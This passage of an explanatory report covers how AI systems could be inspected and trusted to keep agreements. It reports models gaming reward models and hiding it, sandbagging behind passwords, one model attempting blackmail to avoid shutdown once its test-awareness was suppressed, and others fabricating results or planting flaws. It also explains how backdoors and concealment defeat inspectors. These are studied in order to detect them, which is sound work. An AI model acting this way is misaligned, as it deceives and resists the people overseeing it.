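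They then gave the programs less information about their opponents. Each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, and works out what it would do against each one. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the sum reaches a fixed level, which the researchers call caution. Suppose FairBot's list gives a probability of 0.5 to another FairBot, 0.35 to a constant cooperator and 0.15 to a constant defector. FairBot would cooperate with the first two, so the sum is 0.85. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9.

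The lists came from two kinds of signal. Two programs are easy to confuse under the behavioral signal if they act alike against the eight programs, and under the code signal if a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At 0.48, for example, the remaining uncertainty is on average about the same as if the eight candidates had been narrowed down to three.

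The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioral signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With the behavioral signal and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The same happened at every other threshold in the table. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even where full cooperation was possible.

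The top rows are encouraging for imperfect inspection. At a caution of 0.5, the programs could cooperate with about as much uncertainty as they would have after ruling out only one or two of the eight candidates. But high stakes require high caution. If A would lose 198 by being cheated, it needs to be 99 percent sure of its partner. That level of caution falls somewhere between the last two rows, where the programs need to know most or all of what there is to know.

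#### Limits of the experiment

The numbers are unlikely to carry over to other settings. The researchers set the programs' level of caution instead of having the programs derive it from the payoffs. The programs also use their lists rather badly. In both signals, a program's distance from itself is zero, so whenever transparency is above zero, the true opponent has the highest probability on the list, and a program that picked the top entry would always identify its opponent. Some of the failures to cooperate at low transparency therefore come from the programs' decision rule rather than a lack of information.

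A deeper problem is the work needed to prove that a search has failed. One of the eight programs runs its opponent against a constant defector and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot defects against a constant defector, so this program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it finds a proof that the program will cooperate. That proof has to show, among other things, that FairBot's search for a proof that the constant defector cooperates will fail.

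We can see that FairBot will find no proof, because the statement it is trying to prove is false. But the proof system can't assume its own reliability, and FairBot may only use proofs up to a fixed length. Nobody knows whether there is a short enough proof that its search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would also give a short proof that the system contains no short contradiction, and whether that proof exists is an open problem in logic. In general, proving that a search came up empty may take more work than the search did.

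Two of the pairings among the eight programs depend on this problem. The results above assume that the proofs don't fit. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, then disappears before returning. So over some range, more inspection could make an agreement impossible.

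The researchers call their programs toys and say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks. They expect transparency to have a similar effect in those networks, which they consider a danger because they are mainly worried about AI systems colluding against their human overseers.

### Cooperating with whoever is similar

The parties may not need to identify each other's programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that see only one number, a possibly noisy measure of how differently the two programs make the current decision.

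In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold. Each player's program receives a number, which is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its player's threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate, so each player gets 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

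Suppose A tries to defect a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9. This also creates a gap of 0.1 between the players. A's program now defects 20 percent of the time, which raises A's payoff by 0.2. B's program responds to the larger number by defecting 10 percent of the time, which lowers A's payoff by 0.3. A ends up with 1.9 instead of 2, so it has no reason to change its threshold.

Players can still cooperate when this kind of noise is larger, provided they can raise their thresholds to match. If the random amount ranged from 0 to 10, A's gain and loss from the same small change would both be a tenth as large. The partner must gain at least twice what the cooperator gives up. In this game, the cooperator gives up 1 and the partner gains 3. The shape of the noise also matters. If it follows a bell curve and the partner gains exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the players can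 cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how much two programs differ can support as many deals as full transparency does, if it measures the right differences. This holds even if the number can only be 0 or 1. They also show that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, under some natural conditions on how the number measures difference, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which helps with the problem of too many possible deals. A deal in which A defected more often than B would require the two programs to differ, and the number would reflect that.

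The scheme still needs a number that the parties can believe. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a mediator supplies it, or that the parties can see that the same code base produced both programs. Like Leskelä's arbitrator, the mediator would have to be honest and able to understand both programs. The players in the example can choose only their thresholds, so B can't submit a program that looks similar to A's but is designed to defect. If B could submit any program and the measure missed some differences in behavior, B could again deviate without being detected.

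Another experiment tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. It used a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a network cooperates by reproducing a complicated mathematical function. Each player scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other.

In 26 runs that began with random networks, none found a cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff was about −5.3. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and randomly generated networks, learning to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after the practice stage, but less once they had trained against each other.

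### Reading code in practice

People have also tried the program game with real code. In 2013, a LessWrong announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, invited readers to submit programs that could read one another's source code. Its example entry cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates. This is a black-box test with a single input, so an opponent that recognised the test program could cooperate with it and defect against everyone else.

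The three highest-scoring programs of the 21 entered ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. The winner defected most of the time. Luck played a large part, since each pair met only once. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the winner's average score put it third. But the two programs that finished above it in the rerun had defected against almost every opponent in the original tournament. One entrant had expected far more mutual cooperation.

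The most successful program in the rerun cooperated with programs that always cooperated and, against all others, waited nine seconds before defecting. Its author wanted the delay to make opponents that simulated it more than once exceed the time limit and lose a point. A party that doesn't want others to understand it can make inspection slow as well as misleading.

Language models can now do some of the inspection. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They tested the models on the original code, on code without comments or descriptive class names, and on code with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

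The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time on the first two versions and 84 percent on the third. So it mostly followed the logic of the code rather than just guessing from the names. All the models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

An error rate of 12 percent would be good enough for the original Prisoner's Dilemma but far too high if betrayal were worth 200. The comparison favors the models, because the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader. The error rate also combines missed defectors with false alarms, and covers only one easy opponent. The chance of missing a disguised defector could be much higher.

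Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs that played against each other. In each of ten rounds, two copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each program could read the other, and each model saw its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped, for instance by writing misleading code.

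The deceptive models tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't earn much more than the opponents they faced. This is mildly reassuring about short programs, though the evidence is only ten runs per pairing with one model, and deception is harder to hide in a page of Python than among billions of weights.

#### Strategies in plain language

If a language model interprets the code anyway, the parties could skip the code and publish their strategies in prose. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tests this with nine short documents. In each round, one player holds 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the holder's strategy implies. Glass assumes that each extra unit adds less utility the more a player already has,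 so sharing lowers the holder's utility by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43, about five times as much.

Every strategy played every other one, and itself, in both roles. The highest score, 59.1, went to Mirror, which shares with any opponent that would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. For six of the nine strategies, including always sharing and always taking, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

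Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions, and Glass checked them with two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. That is impressive for documents written in ordinary English, but the disagreement rate of 2 to 4 percent is still above the 1 percent limit in the high-stakes example. The models could also all misread a document in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A player gains five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a cooperative player loses about five times as much when others misread its strategy as when it wrongly shares with somebody.

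Sometimes a strategy's text doesn't determine an answer. When two Mirrors meet, it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take. The judging model chose sharing, apparently because someone who wrote such a strategy would want that. Löb's theorem settles this question for FairBot, but Mirror depends on a judge that tends to favor cooperation.

Players may fail to cooperate even when they read each other perfectly. One of the nine strategies, Cooperation coalition, takes from players who always share, because their generosity benefits exploiters. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. When these two meet, each understands the other correctly and each takes everything. Both would share with ordinary cooperators and punish players who always take, but they disagree about how to treat players who always share.

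Glass assumes that everyone can read the strategies with certainty. The judge also carries out whatever a document prescribes, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another, as a real party could. A real party could also write its document to manipulate the judge, which none of the nine players tried to do.

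## Can neural network weights be read well enough?

The programs and documents in those experiments were short enough to read in full, unlike the billions of weights in a large neural network. If B hands over its weights, A can run the network on any input it chooses and get the same output as B would, apart from any random choices, but A can't test every possible input. If the network processes text in small pieces called tokens and has a vocabulary of 100,000 of them, there are 10^50 possible ten-token messages, and next year B's system will process reports and orders that are thousands of tokens long.

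So A can have the weights and still not know whether B's system will share the pie in every situation that could arise. A could test the system in made-up situations, look inside the network for signs of its goals and plans, or try to prove that it will share the pie whatever input it receives. A would learn the most from a proof, but a proof is also the hardest of the three to get for a large network.

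### Testing

Testing works on networks of any size, because the tester only has to run them. Suppose A draws 300 situations at random and B's system shares in all of them. A system that failed to share in 1 percent of situations would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests, so A can be fairly sure the failure rate is below 1 percent.

This conclusion covers only the kind of situation that A drew. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company could add a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the program's decision when an application contains a secret signal called a trigger. The bank could test thousands of real applications without noticing the backdoor, because no ordinary customer would include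 the trigger. Similarly, B could build a system that shares until somebody sends it a password.

### Looking for goals and plans

A probe is a simple formula that uses a network's activations to estimate, for example, whether its answer is a lie. Researchers record the activations during honest and dishonest answers, then look for a weighted sum that separates the two. Suppose two units average 3 and 1 during lies but 1 and 2 during honest answers. Subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's gives 2 for a typical lie and −1 for a typical honest answer, so the probe could flag any answer that scores above 0.5.

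Probes take little compute to run, even on large models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used them on versions of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. But researchers need examples of whatever they want a probe to find, and a probe may pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use.

An inspector can use a feature dictionary without knowing in advance what to look for. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. People or language models then label each entry, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this worked on networks with billions of weights by mid-2024. The survey also lists many weaknesses. Some features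 never activate, some are duplicates, and retraining the dictionary from a different random start can produce different features. A and B could therefore each train a dictionary on the same network and disagree about what they had found.

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk. An inspector who understands some parts of a network may believe it is safe even though its dangerous behavior depends on a part nobody has examined.

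#### Words a model could say but doesn't

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that produces ordinary words instead of features. They measured how a small change in a model's activations affects the chance that it will produce a given word, immediately or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. Applying the result to a model in the middle of a task gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, including many it never produces.

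They tried this on a model that Marks and colleagues had trained in 2025 to have a hidden objective. During training, a separate reward model scores a language model's answers. The trained model had learned that reward models have biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and it tried to exploit these biases while concealing that it did so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

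This result is striking because nothing in the question or the answer would have raised suspicion. But the researchers already knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. A would get long lists of words without knowing which ones mattered. A would also have to look at the right moment. In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared when it began to answer ordinary programming requests, but not when it dealt with other subjects.

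The method also covers only part of what happens in a network. The words account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain, and an idea that has no single-token name may not show up clearly. Models can also perform well-practised tasks without using this part of their activity. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that bad behavior might become automatic too if training reinforced it enough, and they do not claim that their method is sufficient for monitoring. If B's system had practised keeping the pie often enough, A might find no trace of a plan to do so.

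### Systems that recognise tests

A test is informative only if the system would behave the same way in a real situation. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the list of words included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

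In 180 runs, the model never tried to blackmail the executive, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the parts of the activations that corresponded to words like "fake" and "simulation". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, about 7 percent.

A tester who saw only the first 180 runs would have been 95 percent confident that the true rate of blackmail was below 1.7 percent. The rate was about four times that figure once the model had lost most of its ability to recognise the test. Removing parts of the model's activations may have disturbed it in other ways, which could explain some of the increase. The model also still refused in most runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Even so, A should not take the good behavior of B's system in an imagined next year at face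 value if the system could tell that A had imagined it.

The experiment also gives A a way to improve its tests. If A has B's weights, it can try to suppress the recognition and run the test again, which it could not do if it could only send messages to B's system. But A would have to find all the relevant parts of the activations, and the researchers chose theirs based on words they had already seen in these tests.

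#### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to inspect them. Some evidence suggests that this text reveals real reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the activity that their method reads, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at solving maths problems without writing out the steps, but its performance fell far less when it could write them down. They conclude that the model uses written text to hold information it would otherwise have to keep in its activations. A model may therefore find it hard to carry out a long and difficult plan without writing some of it down.

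Other cases show how much a model can leave out of what it writes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about AI research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. The list of words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently concluded that somebody was trying to trick it. It did not tell the user this and instead reported research progress that it had made up. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in a piece of software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the list before the model wrote anything that suggested deception.

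Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the human brain, where most processing never reaches awareness. A model can also act on a rule its developers trained directly into it, without any reasoning to write down. Taylor and colleagues point out that their own deceptive models worked this way, so looking for a confession in their reasoning was useless. A learns something important if B's system writes that it intends to keep the pie, but much less if it writes nothing of the kind.

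### Blind audits

The best evidence on whether inspection works comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden trait and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game with their reward-pleasing model, and three of four teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but the game used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported one in a model that had none.

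Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, included innocent models in their study of sandbagging, which means hiding one's abilities during a test. A would care about sandbagging too, since the danger in the example comes from how strong B will be next year. A red team of three or four people trained five models. Two performed worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might attract suspicion, such as using too many double negatives.

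A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't retrain the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging.

Transcripts and prompts were little help because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to unusual behavior in models that weren't sandbagging. The blue team found the probe results too hard to interpret to rely on them.

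In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team classified two of the five models correctly.

This result is bad for detecting sandbagging but fairly good for removing it. If A only wanted B's system to show its full ability on a test, A could retrain the system without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. But retraining works only when A knows the right answers and can train on the same kind of task. Training on different tasks failed to remove the sandbagging, and A can't get examples from a future in which B is too strong to punish.

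#### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they can play each game only once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 to examine. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviors and had learned not to confess to it. The behaviors included favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

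The agent, which used Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses at the behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat, and in 58.0 percent with its best tool. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many different text openings, and the inspected model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

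Tools that read activations did worse than this, although they helped with some models. On one version of a model that was sceptical about laws on AI, the agent found the scepticism in one run out of 16 by chatting alone and in eight when it also had a feature dictionary. On average, though, dictionaries helped little. Another tool pushed the models' activations towards honesty and lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

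The success rate depended more on how the developers had planted a behavior than on the choice of tool. Some models had learned their behavior from documents that described it, and the best tool found it in more than 80 percent of runs. Other models had learned from examples of the behavior and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools' average success rate on these models was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. B would presumably train its model the second way.

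These figures may understate how well inspection works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a stricter check of 13 AuditBench models, in which only seven clearly showed the behavior they were supposed to have. The agent may therefore have failed on some models because there was little to find. A new method that retrains a limited part of the network uncovered the behavior in all seven.

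In other respects, the success rates overstate the agent's ability as an inspector. It had ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behavior. No model without one was tested, so the rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one. An agent that must always name ten suspicions would be a poor judge of whether B has kept its word.

Inspectors also seem to find mainly the behaviors that models readily describe. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor examined 163 medical models with planted biases. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often the auditor found it by asking questions (correlation 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well results on planted behaviors carry over to behaviors that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviors may be easier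 to find, because the training that plants them changes only a small part of the network.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the unit from the start of the report multiplies its first input by 2 and subtracts the second. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between −1 and 2. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, and a computer can repeat it for each unit to find limits on the whole network's output.

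The limits become less useful as the network grows. Suppose two units each copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the range of each copy will calculate a range of −1 to 1. After many layers, these ranges can become too wide to rule anything out.

Better tools divide the problem into cases. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, so each unit is either on or off. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. The tools avoid checking most of these, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Researchers hold a competition each year to compare their tools' speed and how well they handle larger problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP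 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report on it.

In one well-known case, researchers verified properties of 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They have also verified image classifiers with millions of weights, compared with the billions in language models. These checks usually show only that small changes to one particular picture won't change its label.

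Even a much faster tool would need a precise statement to prove. The aircraft network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write down what it should advise when another plane is close. The statement "B's system will hand over half the pie when A is too weak to object" is not about ranges of numbers, so somebody would first have to specify which of all possible messages mean that A is too weak, and which outputs count as handing over the pie. The Airlock avoids this difficulty by checking single actions.

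### Backdoors that nobody can find

Better tools might eventually overcome these difficulties, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some hidden changes would remain undetectable. They consider a trainer who adds a backdoor to a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) and keeps the secret key used to produce triggers.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only run the network. The inspector cannot, in any feasible amount of time, find a single input on which the altered version differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which also protect much of the world's online banking.

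The second result is that, for certain training methods, even an inspector who has everything, including the weights and the training data, can't tell a network with a backdoor from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems cryptographers have long believed to be hard really are hard.

For A, a backdoor like this would come close to an undetectable deviation, as defined in the previous section. B could show A its weights, pass every test, and send the trigger later. A more intelligent inspector wouldn't do better unless it could solve the mathematical problems, so the theorem would apply to an advanced AI inspector as much as to a human one.

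The second result covers only simple training methods, including one for networks with a single layer of hidden units. As of 2022, it was an open question whether trainers could plant such backdoors using other popular methods. The theorem is about backdoors that someone plants deliberately, which is what A fears, and doesn't show that they arise by accident.

#### A reply, and what A can do instead

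Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers can't achieve this kind of secrecy by poisoning training data, a common way of planting backdoors. In this method, the attacker adds examples with and without the trigger, each labelled with the desired response. Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to teach the network to recognise the trigger. An inspector who also has 1,000 labelled examples can run the same training and get a network that recognises it too. So the attacker can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too complicated for the inspector to learn in the same way.

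Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the inspector's success rose together when the secret was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was not.

This reply helps a model's owner who has already seen some attacks, but it is much less useful to A. The inspector needs examples of the trigger, and B won't use the trigger until next year. B also trains its own system, so it can do more than add training examples. Kaneko notes that earlier researchers hid backdoors through the random numbers used in training or by changing the weights directly, and the proof covers neither method.

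Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for ways to make backdoors harmless without finding them. A could train the network a little more to try to destroy the backdoor, but they show that some backdoors survive this. A could also add random noise to the network's inputs, which might spoil the trigger. This works only if A knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and B could prepare for the noise if B knew about it.

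The most promising remedy is to verify the training itself. If the parties agree on the training method and the data, and B can't choose the random numbers alone, B can prove that it carried out the training correctly. Producing this proof takes much more computation than the training does. This approach would suit a delegate that A and B train together, but it doesn't work well when B contributes expertise that A lacks.

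### Inspectors and the systems they inspect

Nearly all these experiments used human inspectors or fairly weak AI ones. A more capable inspector would probably do better in AuditBench, because many of the agent's failures were simple. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for plain text completion, the agent never used it. In other runs, the agent saw features closely related to the planted behavior in a tool's output but kept asking general questions. An AI inspector could also work for thousands of hours at low cost and repeat an experiment as often as needed.

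Barez and colleagues report, though, that tools for reading a network's internals have so far given such agents no clear advantage over testing its behavior. B's system may also improve at least as fast as A's inspector.

An honest B can make inspection easier by sharing its training data, letting A retrain copies of the system, and not training the system to hide anything. The AuditBench models often confessed when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to. B could also build a system that is easier to read, for instance by training it so that most of its weights are zero. But B can't easily prove that it has nothing to hide. Its network may look exactly like one with a backdoor, and the sandbagging game showed that a harmless habit in an innocent model can look like sandbagging.

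A dishonest B can train its system against the same tools that A will use. B needs only one method of hiding that works, while A has to consider them all. B can also add harmless oddities to waste the inspector's time.

However, current models are not very good at hiding their thoughts on request. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a given subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden subject still appeared among the top five words in nearly every trial, and "damn" appeared among them in 82 percent of trials. This suggests that A has less to fear from a system that decides for itself to conceal something than from one that B has carefully trained to conceal it.

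### How far the measured accuracy falls short

The previous section gives limits on how many cheats an inspection can miss before cheating becomes worthwhile. The table compares those limits with the share of hidden behaviors that inspectors missed in the experiments.

| | Share missed |
|---|---|
| **Limits for a deal** | |
| Original Prisoner's Dilemma | 67% |
| The two pies | 37.5% |
| Betrayal worth 200 | 1% |
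| **Measured** | |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 64.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models, average of all tools | 78% |

If it never accused an honest party, the best tool in AuditBench would be good enough for the original Prisoner's Dilemma but slightly too weak for the two pies. On the hardest models to inspect, the average tool would fail even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When betrayal is worth 200, even the best tool misses 42 times the acceptable number of cheats.

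The agent tended to miss the same things each time, so repeating the same inspection would not make it reliable enough. By chatting alone, the agent found one planted behavior, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but it almost never found the scepticism about AI laws in one version of that model. Two of the other tools revealed that scepticism in 15 of 16 runs. A should therefore combine different methods. But each additional method gives an honest B another chance to fail, and in the sandbagging game every innocent model already failed.

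Researchers would also have trouble showing that an inspection met the 1 percent limit. To be 95 percent confident that it did, they would have to test the inspector on about 300 disguised cheats and see it catch every one. The cheats would have to be as well hidden as any B could produce, and B may know ways of hiding them that the researchers have not thought of.

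## Is the inspected system the one that acts?

Suppose A has overcome all these difficulties and is sure that a network with the weights B handed over will give A half of next year's pie. A has still examined only a file, not the system that will guard B's storehouse next year. B could pass the inspection with one system and put another in charge.

A can rely on its inspection only if three more claims are true: B's decisions come from the inspected weights, B's machines will keep running those weights, and nothing else under B's control can overrule them. Researchers have recently made a lot of progress on the first claim but much less on the last, which matters most for the pie.

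### Identifying the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight in a model's file, as any retraining would, gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. So if B publishes the hash of its weights today, A can check next year whether a file is the one it inspected.

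B can also build a Merkle tree by hashing the file in pieces, then hashing the resulting strings in pairs until only one string remains. B can later reveal a single piece, along with the strings A needs to recompute the final string, and A can confirm that the piece belongs to the original file without seeing the rest. For a file of a million pieces, B needs to reveal about 20 strings.

A hash only identifies a file, however. A can't tell from it which file B's computers load when they decide about the pie.

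### Proving a computation

B can link the file to a decision by attaching a proof that these weights, given this input, produce this output. Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose B claims that P is the product of M and N, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way would take A a trillion steps, but A can check the claim in 300 million. A picks a column of 10,000 random numbers, multiplies N by it, and multiplies M by the result. If P is correct, multiplying P by the same column gives the same answer. If B changed even one entry of P, the answers almost certainly differ, because B didn't know the random numbers when it made the change.

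Modern proof systems apply the same principle to a network's whole computation, including the steps that aren't multiplications. A doesn't have to supply the random numbers. B fixes all the intermediate results by hashing them, then derives the random numbers from the hash, so it can't pick numbers that would hide a false result.

Until recently, proving a large model's replies took far too long. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics chip, and a client can check a proof in about 17 seconds, according to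 Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a second system, which proved 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 50 times as long as Solberg's own software needed to run the model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard engine would need. FlashProve's overhead is similar, at 72 to 94 times.

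To prove everything its AI systems do, B would need dozens of extra chips for each chip in use, which it couldn't afford. But it could easily afford the chips needed to prove the few decisions that open or close the storehouse.

Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about one in 10^31 per attempt, under standard assumptions about hash functions. That is far below the 1 percent limit from the high-stakes example, but A should worry more about bugs. Anthropic's team checked FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

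#### The version that B proves

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, which uses whole numbers instead of the usual rounded decimals. In Solberg's main test, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's only 86.3 percent of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that each of 192 ordinary replies differed from the first choice of FlashProve's integer model in at least one position.

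An integer version can still be a good model. For two other models, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But because an integer version is a different system, A's confidence in the original may not carry over to it. The parties should therefore agree on the integer version first, let A inspect it, and then put that same version in charge of the storehouse.

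Proofs also vary in what they cover. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens, though an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the decision to stop. But its proofs gradually leak the weights, which matters if B wants to keep them secret.

#### Checking only samples

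B could reduce the computing time by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate results of a model with 7 billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds, and revealing each sampled part took far less. A full zkLLM proof for that model took 388 seconds.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, also relies on sampling, which lets a company prove replies from its ordinary model instead of an integer version. Song wants to catch companies that save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. For that purpose, he can accept default settings under which a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A couldn't accept them, because changing one word turns "open the storehouse" into "lock the storehouse",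 and B would willingly do all of the honest computation and then change that word.

### Running it again

In this example, A has the weights, so it could run them on the same input and compare the outputs. But the same model often gives different replies to the same input because computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001.

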